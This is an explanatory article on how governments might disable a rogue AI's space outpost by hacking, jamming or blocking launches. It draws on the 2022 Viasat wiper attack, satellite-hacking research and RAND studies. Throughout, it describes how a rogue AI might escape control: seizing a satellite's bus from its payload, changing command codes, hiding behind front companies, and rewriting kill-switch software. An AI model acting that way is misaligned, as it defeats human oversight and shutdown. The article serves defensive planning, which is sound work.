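# Cyber attack, jamming and blockade against a rogue AI's outpost in space

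## What a space foothold is and how it depends on Earth

A rogue AI acts against the wishes of its developers and of governments, and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. A space foothold is equipment off Earth that such an AI controls and can run on, from a few satellites to a factory on the Moon. None exists today. The idea has drawn attention because the usual plans for stopping a rogue AI assume that it runs in a building on the ground. *escape velocity*, Anton Leicht's essay on AI policy after data centres move to orbit, lists these plans as sending in troops, pouring water on the chips and shutting down the power stations. Soldiers and electricity companies cannot reach hardware orbiting 500 km above the Earth.

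Governments could try to destroy a foothold with a missile or another satellite. They could also use non-destructive options, which disable, isolate or starve a target without breaking it apart. These include attacking its software, command links and power, jamming its communications, and denying it launches and supplies.

### Captured satellites, orbital data centres and factories

The most modest foothold would be a set of captured satellites. *Embracing orbital warfare*, a primer from the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, counts over 16,000 active satellites, up from just over 3,000 five years earlier. Most fly in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km high. Others sit in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km up, where a satellite stays over one point on the equator. An ordinary satellite's computer is far too weak to run a large AI model, so a captured fleet would mostly serve as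 relays and cameras for an AI running on chips elsewhere.

An orbital data centre removes that limit. It consists of one or more satellites that carry AI chips and run them on solar power. *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (O'Callaghan, 2026) describes an early one, Starcloud-1, a spacecraft the size of a small fridge that reached orbit in November 2025 with an Nvidia chip on board. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Forethought, 2026), a feasibility study, reports that China has a constellation of 12 working satellites that has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit. *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers* (Gough, 2026) reports the approval of a much larger system, SpaceX's Starmind, with up to a million satellites. An AI would not have to break into an orbital data centre if it was already running there when its operators lost control of it.

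The foothold least dependent on Earth would be a factory on the Moon or an asteroid that makes its own parts from local rock. A factory's closure is the share of its parts, usually by mass, that it can make this way, and at 100% it would need no parts from Earth. The forum post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, which its author labels a quick draft, describes how an AI that escapes into space could build with the material there until it had a weapon that no defender on Earth could stop. The weapon could be a giant laser or an asteroid on a collision course. A commenter answered that structures in space break easily and that a defender on Earth would have the advantage at first. The author tended to agree, but replied that the AI could build farther out. Both may be right, in which case much depends on how long the defender's advantage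 lasts.

### The parts of a space system

Every space system has a ground segment (the control centres, antennas and networks on Earth that run it), one or more spacecraft, links between the two, and users with their own terminals. Instructions travel up a radio or laser command link, and status reports return by a downlink.

According to *Space Threat Assessment 2018*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, a hacker can get into a satellite system through the antennas on satellites and ground stations, the landlines that connect those stations to other networks, or the users' terminals. Ground stations also depend on the local power grid and water supply. Russia attacked the Viasat satellite network through its ground segment in 2022.

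Jamming disrupts the links by transmitting noise so that a receiver cannot pick out the wanted signal. An uplink jammer, which blocks commands to the satellite, must be within the field of view of the satellite's receiving antenna. A downlink jammer can be weaker because it only has to match the faint signal arriving from orbit, but it must be in view of each ground terminal it targets. Spoofing means transmitting a false signal that a receiver accepts as real. A spoofer who did this on the command link could take control of the satellite.

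Some attacks can damage or disable a spacecraft without breaking it apart. An intruder in the command system could burn off the propellant or damage the electronics and sensors, which CSIS says could result in the spacecraft's permanent loss. A powerful laser can degrade solar panels. High-powered microwaves can corrupt memory or burn out circuits, though they weaken with distance and work best from another satellite in a similar orbit or from a high-flying platform.

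Interdiction, in the sense of stopping supplies before they reach their user, targets launch sites, factories and cargo through refusal, seizure or blockade. It does not act on any of these parts directly. American military doctrine uses the word differently. According to the Council on Geostrategy, the US Space Force's "space link interdiction" covers jamming and hacking, while "orbital strike" targets spacecraft and "terrestrial strike" targets ground stations.

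In a war between states, each side wants to disable the other's ground segment. If a rogue AI captured a constellation, the defenders might still hold the official ground segment, but the spacecraft would no longer accept its commands. Any antennas the AI used on Earth could be rented under false names or belong to people who did not know they were serving it. The defenders might first have to find these stations before anyone could jam or unplug them.

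### Reach, upkeep and growth

"Cutting off" a foothold can mean three quite different things, because Earth could supply it with three different things.

An AI in orbit would need two-way communications with Earth to earn money, persuade people, break into computers or direct helpers. Without them, it could do little to anyone on the ground unless it had a weapon or had left copies of itself behind.

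A space foothold also depends on Earth for ground control, spare parts and replacement satellites. *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports on a study by the physicist Slava Turyshev of how data centers in space could be maintained. At present, nobody can maintain them. Forethought assumes that chips that fail in orbit are never repaired, models the loss at about 9% of computing power a year, and expects operators to replace it by launching more satellites.

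Finally, a foothold depends on Earth to grow. Even one that could repair itself might be unable to expand, because new chips and the machines that make them come from a small number of factories on the ground. An orbital data centre relies on the same rockets for upkeep and growth. A lunar factory might handle some of its own upkeep, for example by casting metal beams, but never be able to make the processors it needs to expand.

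If governments closed every ground station that received an orbital data centre's traffic, the AI on board would lose its access to Earth, but its chips would keep running on solar power. If a deceived or complicit company kept launching satellites, the AI would also keep getting replacements and new capacity. Leicht similarly judges that losing the receiving stations would hurt their owners but would not be catastrophic for AI agents in orbit, who could wait for someone to set up a station elsewhere. He considers the launch sites the more important lever. Halting launches but leaving the links open would also be a problem, because the AI would keep full access to Earth until its hardware wore out.

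### Why choose pressure over destruction

Debris is the plainest reason to prefer non-destructive means over destroying the outpost. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), an annual survey of weapons against space systems, counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from tests by the United States, Russia, China and India, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. Those came from a small number of test targets, whereas an orbital data centre might have thousands of satellites in orbits that other spacecraft also use. The survey found that only non-destructive means have so far been used in active conflicts.

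Some of these measures are also reversible, which is important if the evidence of a takeover is thin. Communications can return to normal once a jammer is switched off, and a government can let grounded rockets fly again. Hacking or microwaves, however, can permanently ruin a satellite. Leicht worries that a government with no option except shooting might overreact to a mild incident and wreck its own country's infrastructure.

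The methods also differ in speed. Jamming and a launch ban could both begin immediately, because jammers for many kinds of satellite signal are cheap and on open sale, and a regulator can stop launches from its own territory with an order. The ban would take far longer to show an effect. A cyberattack can begin only after someone has gathered detailed knowledge of the target.

The weakness of all these methods is that an isolated AI may keep running. Jamming cuts off its communications but does not stop its chips. Even an attack on the spacecraft may leave doubt. CSIS notes that someone who fires a laser or microwave weapon at a satellite may not learn whether it worked, whereas a missile hit leaves fragments that anyone can track. A foothold that had gone quiet could therefore be disabled, damaged, or still working and waiting.

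Leicht wants every orbital data centre to have remote oversight and a kill switch built in before launch. For the most cautious, he proposes a dead man's switch, which would turn the chips off unless they kept receiving permission to run. Nobody can add this switch after launch. With one in place, and as long as the AI could not disable it, jamming the permission signal would itself shut the AI down, and the common weakness would largely disappear.

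### RAND's study of a rogue AI on Earth

The closest published analysis is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND. It concerns an AI on Earth that has spread, or soon will, through computers around the world and threatens catastrophe. Vermeer asked what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with global reach, and examined three options.

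One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. The resulting electromagnetic pulse induces voltages in wires and antennas, peaking at about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a single burst produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 bursts. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field by a factor of ten, and large computing halls may be well shielded too. The pulse would probably do more damage to the power grid, which people need, than to the AI's chips. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

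Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer thinks the domain name system is the easiest target, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But domain names exist for human convenience, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean dealing with more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over a thousand exchange points, and satellite connections would still work. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its eradication without the internet.

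The remaining option is to use other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that multiply and use up the computing power the AI could otherwise use, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. The hunter/killer would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. But a hunter/killer restricted enough to be safe might be too restricted to win. Vermeer rates these tools as relatively more likely to work than the other options, but also as highly speculative.

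He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and advance planning therefore matter more. Little had changed by September 2026, when Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that AI companies were building emergency brakes, but researchers still did not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

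Each option changes if the AI is in space. The electromagnetic pulse that Vermeer analysed strikes equipment on the ground. A nuclear explosion in space would harm satellites mainly through a lasting rise in radiation, which wears out every unshielded spacecraft in the affected orbits, whoever owns it, so it would not spare the orbital environment. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* describes such blasts as a way to degrade communications both on the ground and in the sky. An internet shutdown becomes a narrower task, since one outpost may have only a few links to Earth, though a constellation that talks directly to millions of small dishes would be nearly as hard to silence as the internet. Hunter software has to reach the outpost through a link, so a defender who jams that link also blocks the software.

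Two of Vermeer's starting assumptions also need rethinking for a foothold in space. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because they do not scale to an AI that is everywhere. A foothold has a specific location, so local measures become an option again, though they do nothing about copies on the ground. He also assumed that the AI could survive and function without human maintainers. That may not hold in space, and any plan to starve a foothold depends on its being false.

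### Attribution

All of this assumes that governments know they face a rogue AI. RAND tested that in 2025 with a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025). Four groups of 11 to 14 people, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody told the players who was behind it. A week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it and were spreading worldwide.

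The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They did not think the country could do both, so they looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Four runs of a two-hour game show how some experienced people reason under pressure, but they are little evidence of whether any of those steps would work.

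The problem would probably be worse in orbit. A captured satellite would still legally belong to the company or state that launched it, so its behaviour would at first look like the owner's doing. Interference is also hard to interpret. CSIS cites an American general's statement in 2015 that the US military was jamming its own communications satellites 23 times a month on average. A government that jammed a Chinese constellation because it suspected a rogue AI on board would appear to Beijing to be attacking China. Grounding its own country's rockets for a few weeks would carry much less risk of being mistaken for an attack.

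## The 2022 Viasat attack: disabling a satellite network from the ground

On 24 February 2022, the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers knocked tens of thousands of modems off a satellite network while the satellite kept working normally. The satellite, KA-SAT, sits in geostationary orbit and provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. The American company Viasat had recently bought it from the French operator Eutelsat, whose Italian subsidiary, Skylogic, still ran the ground segment during the handover.

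Mark Colaluca, Viasat's head of information security, said in a 2023 conference talk that the network served 110,000 to 120,000 modems at the time of the attack, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. Some customers were military. Ukraine's armed forces relied on Viasat for command and control, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022).

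### From a login page to the modems

The intrusion began the evening before, on 23 February, when someone started trying to log in to the virtual private network (VPN) at the control centre in Turin. Administrators used the VPN, a protected connection over the internet, to reach the network's servers. Several login attempts failed before one worked. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, another account of Colaluca's talk, puts the attempts at 5 pm local time, and CyberScoop puts them at about 6 pm. Viasat's March 2022 incident report attributes the intrusion to a misconfigured VPN appliance.

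The intruders then moved to management servers that showed how many modems were online. *Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT Incident & Implications for Distributed Communication Environments* (Slowik, 2024), a review by an analyst at the American research organisation MITRE, reports that around midnight the intruders reached a server that delivered files and software updates to the modems. Over the next three to four hours they used this access to send out a wiper, a program that erases a device's memory. They started it with an ordinary management command, and the modems had no way to detect that intruders had sent it.

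Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen (2022), researchers at the security company SentinelOne, identified the AcidRain wiper after someone in Italy uploaded a copy to a public malware database. In *AcidRain*, they describe a fairly crude tool that overwrites files, then the flash memory that holds the modem's software, and then restarts the device, which can no longer get online. The wiper tries every likely name for a storage device instead of only the one this modem uses. The researchers thought the attackers either did not know the modem's software well or wanted a tool they could reuse on other equipment.

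In its first report, Viasat mentioned only "legitimate, targeted management commands" and no malware. The company later accepted SentinelOne's analysis (The Record, *Viasat confirms report of wiper malware used in Ukraine cyberattack*).

The Spanish researcher Ruben Santamarta compared the memory of a wiped modem with that of a working one. In Reversemode's *VIASAT incident* (2022), he reports that the modem's software included a function that let the management server install and run any program without checking for a cryptographic signature proving its origin. He did not claim that the attackers had used this function, but it would explain how one server could ruin so many devices so quickly.

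### The flood from inside the network

A second disruption overlapped with the first. At 03:02 UTC, about ten minutes after Vladimir Putin announced the invasion, Viasat and Skylogic detected a flood of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine or equipment attached to them. Staff forced these modems offline, but others took their place. The number of connected modems fell slowly until about 04:15 UTC. Over the next 45 minutes, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped out and did not try to reconnect.

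A modem joins the network by asking a server for an address, and the flood exploited this step. Colaluca said that Viasat's servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so a modem that lost its connection could not rejoin. Slowik also describes a more selective version, in which the attackers sent forged requests in the name of a chosen terminal and the server's refusal disconnected it. When the network's administrators blocked this method, the attackers switched to other kinds of message that had the same effect. Versions of the flood went on for weeks.

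Repeating the wiper attack would require breaking into the management network, whereas the flood required only control of some equipment that already had permission to connect. Slowik considers the flood more worrying for that reason, although nobody has explained publicly how the attackers got hold of the equipment.

### Losses and recovery

Colaluca put the loss at 40,000 to 45,000 modems, roughly a third to two-fifths of the network. The EU's cybersecurity agency had counted at least 27,000, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The summary lists users in Germany, France, Poland, the Czech Republic and the United Kingdom among those affected. The attack hit most of the modems that had been active in Ukraine, according to Viasat's report.

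The best-known effect outside Ukraine was on 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon, with a combined capacity of about 11 gigawatts. Their operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely, but the turbines switched to automatic operation and kept generating power. CCDCOE says the link was down for several weeks, whereas Slowik calls the outage brief and of little consequence. They may be describing different things, since Germany's information security agency found that grid operators had other means of communication, and Enercon's own link could have been down for much longer than grid operators were affected.

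Viasat says it largely stabilised the network within hours and fully within several days, but getting customers back online took longer. Some modems could receive a repair over the air, but others could not connect to download it, and the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March. Thousands of customers were still offline in May. Viasat also moved the service to new infrastructure, which Colaluca said took about six months.

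Viasat has given conflicting accounts of whether the attack destroyed the modems. Its report says that a factory reset fully restores them. But Advanced Television's *Viasat* (2022) reports that the company's chairman, Mark Dankberg, said many had suffered permanent damage, and the British government quoted the company as saying that tens of thousands "cannot be repaired". Most likely, the electronics were undamaged, but sending customers new modems was easier than resetting the old ones in their homes.

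Viasat found no evidence that the attack had involved or impaired the KA-SAT satellite or its supporting ground equipment. The attackers had broken into the system that manages customers' modems, which is separate from the system that controls the satellite. The damage was limited to one consumer partition of the network. Aircraft and government users whom Viasat managed directly kept their service through the same satellite.

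### Why attackers start on the ground

The Viasat attack is the clearest example of a common pattern, in which hackers disable a satellite network by attacking its equipment on the ground. In June 2023, hackers struck Dozor-Teleport, a Russian satellite communications provider. The Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, a group of volunteer hackers, claimed the attack two years later as revenge for Viasat, according to Via Satellite (2025). The group said it had knocked out more than 3,000 ground stations and users' terminals after a few weeks of work, but nobody outside the group has confirmed these numbers. It chose targets on the ground because they are easier to hack than a satellite.

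Clémence Poirier, a researcher at ETH Zurich, tracks cyberattacks on the space sector through Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. Her *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025* (2026) counted 407 in 2025. *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026), her article in Via Satellite, identifies at least 25 in the first two months of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. In every attack she identified, the hackers got in through the ground segment or a company's office computers, and none appears to have affected a satellite in orbit.

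Her method favours groups that publicise their attacks, and a state that had secretly broken into a spacecraft would not announce it on Telegram. Still, these counts suggest that hackers can routinely reach the ground segment but seldom get further. Poirier also judges that physical strikes remain the most effective way to disrupt space services. In March 2026 a Hezbollah missile destroyed ground stations in Israel belonging to the satellite operator SES. If a government knew where a rogue AI's antennas were and had police or soldiers nearby, it would have little need for malware.

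Slowik points out that if the Viasat attackers had broken into the systems that control the satellite, they might have used its legitimate controls to send it harmful commands. He knew of no case in which anyone had done this.

### Attribution and what remains disputed

Western governments took 75 days to publicly name the attacker. In late March an American official said that the United States had "not yet attributed that attack". On 10 May the EU, the United States, Britain and others jointly blamed Russia. According to the EU's declaration, reprinted in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022), the attack came an hour before the invasion and helped it. Britain's cybersecurity centre considered it "almost certain" that Russia was responsible, according to the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an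 hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022). Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations.

Attributing the attack took 75 days even under favourable conditions. The victim cooperated, investigators had the malware, and a war had started the same morning, which left one obvious suspect. The Dozor attackers posed as the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and their identity remained in question for two years. If a satellite network malfunctioned in peacetime, governments could easily spend months deciding whether a hostile state, a criminal group or a rogue AI was responsible.

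Nobody has explained how the intruders got a working login for the VPN. Santamarta suspected stolen credentials or an unpatched appliance, because attackers had heavily targeted Skylogic's brand of appliance in 2021. Colaluca said in 2023 that the hackers had not used a previously unknown flaw or a default password, and that his company had considered whether an insider was involved.

Experts have also disagreed about the flood. In a 2022 *Aerospace America* article, the journalist Valentino quotes Gregory Falco, who co-wrote a Johns Hopkins University study of the attack and saw "absolutely no empirical evidence" for the flood. Falco objected that a wiped modem cannot send traffic. But the attackers could have flooded the network from some modems while they wiped others, and Viasat has since described the flood in detail. Santamarta thought the flood was a diversion. Slowik finds the methods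 and timing of the flood and the wiping so different that he suspects at least two Russian teams, working without coordination. Outsiders cannot resolve these disagreements because the evidence for the flood comes almost entirely from Viasat.

It is also unclear whether the attackers meant to hit the rest of Europe. The Danish Ministry of Defence published an assessment that Russia knew of the destructive effects beyond Ukraine. Santamarta reasoned that the attackers probably lacked the deepest access, because with it they could have confined the damage to Ukraine.

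### Which footholds would have the same weak point

The attackers needed only one successful login because every modem in that part of the network accepted commands from the same management system on Earth. A similar attack could work against a rogue AI only if its equipment also accepts commands from a system on the ground that other people can reach. No one has tried this, so what follows is inferred from how the Viasat network was built.

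Captured commercial satellites would have such a point at first. An AI that took over a constellation through its operator's control centre would depend on a building with human staff, power switches and network cables. The defenders could walk in, or ask the engineers who designed the system how to lock the intruder out, and might not need to hack anything. The AI's best reply would be to change the codes the satellites accept and move to antennas the defenders did not know about. This might take minutes or weeks, depending on the satellites' design, and the defenders' chances would be much better before it finished.

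A front company would probably keep its weak point for longer. Suppose an AI ran an orbital data centre through a firm whose employees believed they worked for ordinary owners. The firm would need licences, contractors, remote logins and antennas. It might well rent the antennas, since the UK government's *Cyber risks of cloud computing in the ground segment* (2025) finds that the use of rented ground stations is growing rapidly. Poirier notes that renting makes an operator depend on a provider, which could restrict its access over a political disagreement. A government that already suspected the firm could order the provider to close the account.

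Hacking such a company would make more sense if it was in a country that refused to help, or if the defenders wanted to gather information before they acted. The intruders in Turin had access to lists of the modems online before they wiped any. With the same access to a front company, defenders could learn which stations and terminals served the AI, which is otherwise one of their hardest problems, and then disable them all at once.

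An AI that had moved control aboard would have no such point. Its spacecraft would take instructions from software in orbit, and ground stations would only relay messages. An intruder in a station could block or read some traffic but could not issue commands the spacecraft had to accept. The defenders would have to attack the onboard software directly, which would be much harder and has far fewer precedents.

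The Viasat attack probably also makes such operations look easier than they would be against an AI. Colaluca said that "a little bit more hygiene" could probably have stopped the simpler part of the attack. Slowik gives single-factor authentication, a login with no second check, as an example of the immature security that can leave a control centre open. Valentino's experts blamed the industry's web of subcontractors, and some wondered whether the attackers chose Viasat because the network was changing hands. A capable AI running its own network would not have to tolerate these weaknesses, and human defenders already use AI to find them. Toropin (2026), in *AI-assisted tool helped secure satellite communication system after 2022 Russian hacking*, reports on a commercial tool that includes technology used to secure Viasat's network after the attack. An AI would find a front company harder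 to secure than its own software, because the company would still have to give passwords to people.

The remote kill switch that Leicht wants on orbital data centres would, by design, make them accept commands from a system on Earth, as the modems did. It would need far better protection than the server in Turin, since a hostile state that gained control of it could switch off healthy satellites. And if the AI could rewrite the software that responds to the switch, the switch would no longer work by the time anyone needed it.

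### Disabling the users and disabling the spacecraft

Even a completely successful attack like the one on Viasat would leave the hardware in orbit running. KA-SAT kept its power and position when its users lost service. Starlink's satellites also kept running when Russia lost access to them on 1 February 2026, without any hacking. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) says that shutdown pushed Russia to rely on its own satellites.

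The effect of disabling ground terminals depends on what the AI uses its foothold for. Captured satellites would serve it mostly as relays, so it would lose most of what it had gained if the terminals they connect stopped working. An orbital data centre is valuable mainly for the computer in space, which makes it more like the Enercon turbines. Their operators could no longer monitor them once the link was cut, but the turbines kept running because they had their own source of power and could operate automatically. An AI in control of its own spacecraft could likewise keep planning how to get back onto the network.

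A rogue AI might not have to wait long for replacement terminals. Viasat got tens of thousands of replacement modems to distributors in about five weeks, using ordinary couriers and help from customers who wanted their internet back. An AI's helpers would need far fewer, perhaps a handful, and could keep spares on hand. To make the outage last, defenders would have to find and seize the replacements or keep attacking each one as it connected. The Russian flood did something like this second option to chosen terminals for weeks, but it relied on access to a public network that accepts thousands of customers. Outsiders would not have that access if the AI's outpost communicated only with a few known stations.

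Russia wanted Ukrainian commanders out of touch while its troops crossed the border, so a few hours of confusion were enough, even if every modem worked again by summer. Governments facing a rogue AI could use a few hours in the same way only if they had another operation ready, such as raiding the front company's offices, seizing its ground stations or deleting copies of the AI from computers on Earth. They would probably get only one good chance, since Viasat's attackers kept trying for more than a year after February 2022 and found the rebuilt network much harder to disrupt.

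## Tests of hacking satellites, and an AI as the defender

The Viasat attackers did not hack the satellite itself. Since 2023, researchers with the owners' permission have hacked two spacecraft in orbit and laboratory copies of satellites' computers, but nobody was trying to keep them out. A rogue AI would defend its outpost, and might know the software better than its attackers.

### Flaws in satellites' own software

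A satellite has two main parts, the bus and the payload. The bus handles power, pointing and commands. The payload does the job the satellite was launched for, and in an orbital data centre it would be the AI chips. The bus can usually switch the payload off, but the payload is not supposed to control the bus, so anyone who wants to control the whole spacecraft has to get into the bus computer.

Before 2023, outsiders had hardly studied the software on bus computers because manufacturers kept it secret. After a long effort, Johannes Willbold and colleagues persuaded the owners of three satellites to share it. Willbold's university, Ruhr University Bochum (2023), described the resulting study, *Space Odyssey*, as partly an attempt to bring satellite engineers and security researchers together.

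The smallest of the three, ESTCube-1, was an Estonian university satellite that went out of service in 2015. OPS-SAT was a flying test laboratory that the European Space Agency (ESA) operated from 2019. Flying Laptop, the largest, belonged to the University of Stuttgart and had a main computer from Airbus. The researchers searched the satellites' machine code for mistakes and tested some of those mistakes on replicas. For ESTCube-1, they rebuilt the main computer from the same parts, broke in through its command interface and made an attached loudspeaker play a sound, which proved that they could run any program. For OPS-SAT, they wrote an emulator, a program that imitates the satellite's processor, and took control of it. They had no copy of Flying Laptop's hardware, so they could only study its code.

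The researchers found 13 vulnerabilities in all. While it was in service, ESTCube-1 would have accepted commands from anyone with a suitable ground station. OPS-SAT's software could check who had sent the commands arriving on one of its radios, but the developers had turned the check off. An intruder could have replaced the stored software on either satellite and, on ESTCube-1 at least, made the takeover permanent. Flying Laptop was better protected. It encrypted its commands, and the researchers found no connection between its payload and its bus.

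Willbold's team also surveyed 19 satellite engineers, who described 17 satellites. The survey took four months because few engineers wanted to talk. Nine of the satellites had some protection against commands from strangers, three had none, and the engineers could not or would not answer for the other five. When asked what the protection was, the engineers named a secret message format as often as encryption. Only two said that anyone had tried to break into their satellite as a test.

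Later work has found much the same. For *Unencrypted Flying Objects* (2025), McAmis, Haas and colleagues interviewed eight members of American university satellite clubs and examined the code of three projects. All three had flaws that an attacker on the ground could exploit. *SpyChain* (2025), a paper on the supply chains of small satellites, points out that a spacecraft may combine NASA's strictly checked flight software with sensors or radios that have had no such checks. In late 2026, CYSAT, a European organiser of space cybersecurity conferences, reported that a flaw in one model of satellite radio had put 28 missions at risk.

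Most of this evidence comes from small satellites, often built by students or from cheap standard parts. Large commercial operators do not publish their code, so these studies are weak evidence of how well a big constellation would resist an attack. CYSAT has also covered a four-year effort to hack Starlink's user terminal, which anyone can buy and take apart, unlike a satellite.

### Two attacks on spacecraft in orbit

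In 2023, ESA let a team from Thales Alenia Space, a European satellite manufacturer, attack OPS-SAT in orbit. The satellite suited the exercise because outside groups already ran experimental programs on it. The team uploaded a program that looked harmless but contained a weakness, then used it to reach the control layer, which was off limits to experimenters. The team then replaced a picture from the satellite's camera and turned the spacecraft away from its normal direction. According to ESA (2023), its controllers recovered the satellite and removed the compromised software by resetting the working memory.

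ESA gave the attackers inside information and let them practise on an identical copy of the satellite on the ground. It also knew about the attack in advance and kept overall control throughout. This was the only ESA satellite that ran outsiders' programs, so the same route would not have worked on the others. Recovery was easy because the whole experiment took place in memory that a reset wipes.

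The exercise is probably a better model of an AI taking over the satellite it runs on than of people taking one back. An AI in an orbital data centre would also begin as a program on the payload. If the payload could send commands to the bus, as on OPS-SAT, the AI might seize the whole spacecraft. If the payload and bus had no connection, as on Flying Laptop, the AI would have to take control through the operator's control centre on Earth.

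The other attack took place in August 2023, in the final of Hack-A-Sat, a contest that the US Space Force and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) sponsor. Earlier finals had used simulators on the ground, but this one used Moonlighter, a toaster-sized satellite. AFRL says the satellite's makers designed it to be hacked and left out propulsion for safety. More than 700 teams entered and five reached the final in Las Vegas, according to Breaking Defense's *Italian team wins Space Force’s first on-orbit Hack-A-Sat contest* (2023). Seven of the nine challenges involved the satellite in orbit. In one, the teams had to get around its block on photographing certain places.

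The winning Italian team received $50,000, but no team managed to point the satellite at a chosen target and photograph it, according to Payload's *Moonlighter’s Second Act To Test Cyber Tech In Orbit*. The competitors were some of the best hackers in the world, and they had two days to work on a satellite that its makers wanted them to hack. People trying to disable a rogue AI's satellite would not need as much control as that photograph required. They might succeed by turning its solar panels away from the Sun for long enough, or by switching off its payload.

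### Why some satellites obey strangers

Encryption scrambles a command so that eavesdroppers cannot read it. Authentication proves that the command came from the operator and that nobody has altered it. In a common method, the control centre and the satellite share a secret key. The control centre feeds the command and the key into a mathematical function, which produces a short tag, and sends the tag with the command. The satellite repeats the calculation and carries out the command only if the two tags match. Each command also includes a running number, which lets the satellite reject a valid command that someone has recorded and sent again.

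The satellite Flying Laptop had encryption but no authentication. Willbold and colleagues suspected that its developers had wrongly assumed that nobody could tamper with a command they could not read.

Many older satellites have neither. Their operators relied on keeping the message format secret and on few people being able to afford a ground station. A basic station can now cost less than $10,000. In February 2026, Kyiv Post cited a senior European intelligence official who said that many European satellites still receive unencrypted commands because they were launched years ago without advanced onboard computers or any means of encryption. Their owners cannot send a technician to add the missing parts.

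The official was talking about Luch 1 and Luch 2, two satellites that Russia launched in 2014 and 2023. They have approached European communications satellites to within five kilometres and followed some of them for months, according to RAND's *How Russia Is Intercepting Communications from European Satellites* (2026). When a Luch satellite is between a European satellite and its ground station, it can pick up the signals sent to that satellite. Major General Michael Traut, who heads Germany's military space command, presumed that the Luch satellites had intercepted command links, according to a Financial Times report republished by GeoGarage (2026). If so, Russia could imitate the signals that control the European satellites. So far, RAND classes Luch 1 and Luch 2 as spying satellites, not weapons, and there is no public evidence that Russia has sent a false command to any of their targets.

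The work on customers' traffic is much more thorough. For *Don't Look Up* (2025), Zhang, Dai and colleagues put an ordinary satellite dish on a university roof in San Diego and recorded signals from 39 geostationary satellites. Half of the links carried unencrypted internet traffic. Using equipment that costs several hundred dollars, they found phone calls, text messages, bank network traffic and military tracking data. *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites* (2025), a summary of the study, explains that encryption takes up bandwidth, can need more power than a remote terminal has, sometimes requires a paid licence, and makes faults harder to find. *Cybersecurity analysis of the Iridium satellite network* (Laskov, 2026) found that the satellite phone network's voice, messaging and data services are also unencrypted.

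Neither study looked at command links, and an operator may well protect its commands while leaving its customers' calls unencrypted. The studies do show how long an industry can leave a known weakness in place. A rogue AI would presumably encrypt its traffic from the start, so defenders should not expect to read it with a rooftop dish.

Satellites without authentication would be the easiest for an AI to capture and for its opponents to recapture, because they would accept commands from anyone who could reach them with a strong enough signal. Neither side could hold such a satellite securely without loading new software to check commands, and some of the older computers may be too weak to run it.

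### What people could use against an AI

An AI that captured satellites would be using hardware that people had designed. The manufacturer would have the drawings, the source code, a list of known faults and often a working copy on the ground, like the one the Thales team practised on. Its engineers could test an attack on that copy for weeks before using it on the captured satellites. The AI could steal much of the same information if it had been inside the company's network, but the company would still have it.

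The AI could not fix some flaws. A fault in a radio chip or a reaction wheel (a device for turning the spacecraft) is in the hardware, so a software patch may only be able to work around it. Suppliers also sell the same parts to many customers. Willbold's team found a serious mistake in a file storage program used on about 75 spacecraft, although whether anyone can exploit it depends on how each satellite uses the program.

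Replacing a satellite's software by radio can be slow. ESTCube-1's team told the researchers that uploading a complete new version took from several days to a week, because the radio link was slow and shared with other traffic. An AI working from Earth would face the same delay with similar satellites, a much shorter one with a modern broadband constellation, and none if it was already running on board.

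Patching is also risky, because a serious mistake in a new version of the bus software may make the satellite stop responding permanently. Human operators therefore test patches on a copy first. An AI with a single spacecraft would have to get the patch right the first time unless it could build an accurate simulation, but an AI with a thousand identical satellites could try the patch on one of them first.

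Many satellites have a fallback for regaining control. ESTCube-1 had a separate antenna that listened only for an emergency reset signal, and ESA says it could always return OPS-SAT to a safe state. People could restart a satellite in a condition they trust if such a reset works through dedicated circuits and the AI cannot rewrite the software that the satellite loads afterwards. Losing power can also restore control, as it did with the satellite Galaxy 15, but Willbold and colleagues warn that some satellites cannot restart after their batteries drain completely.

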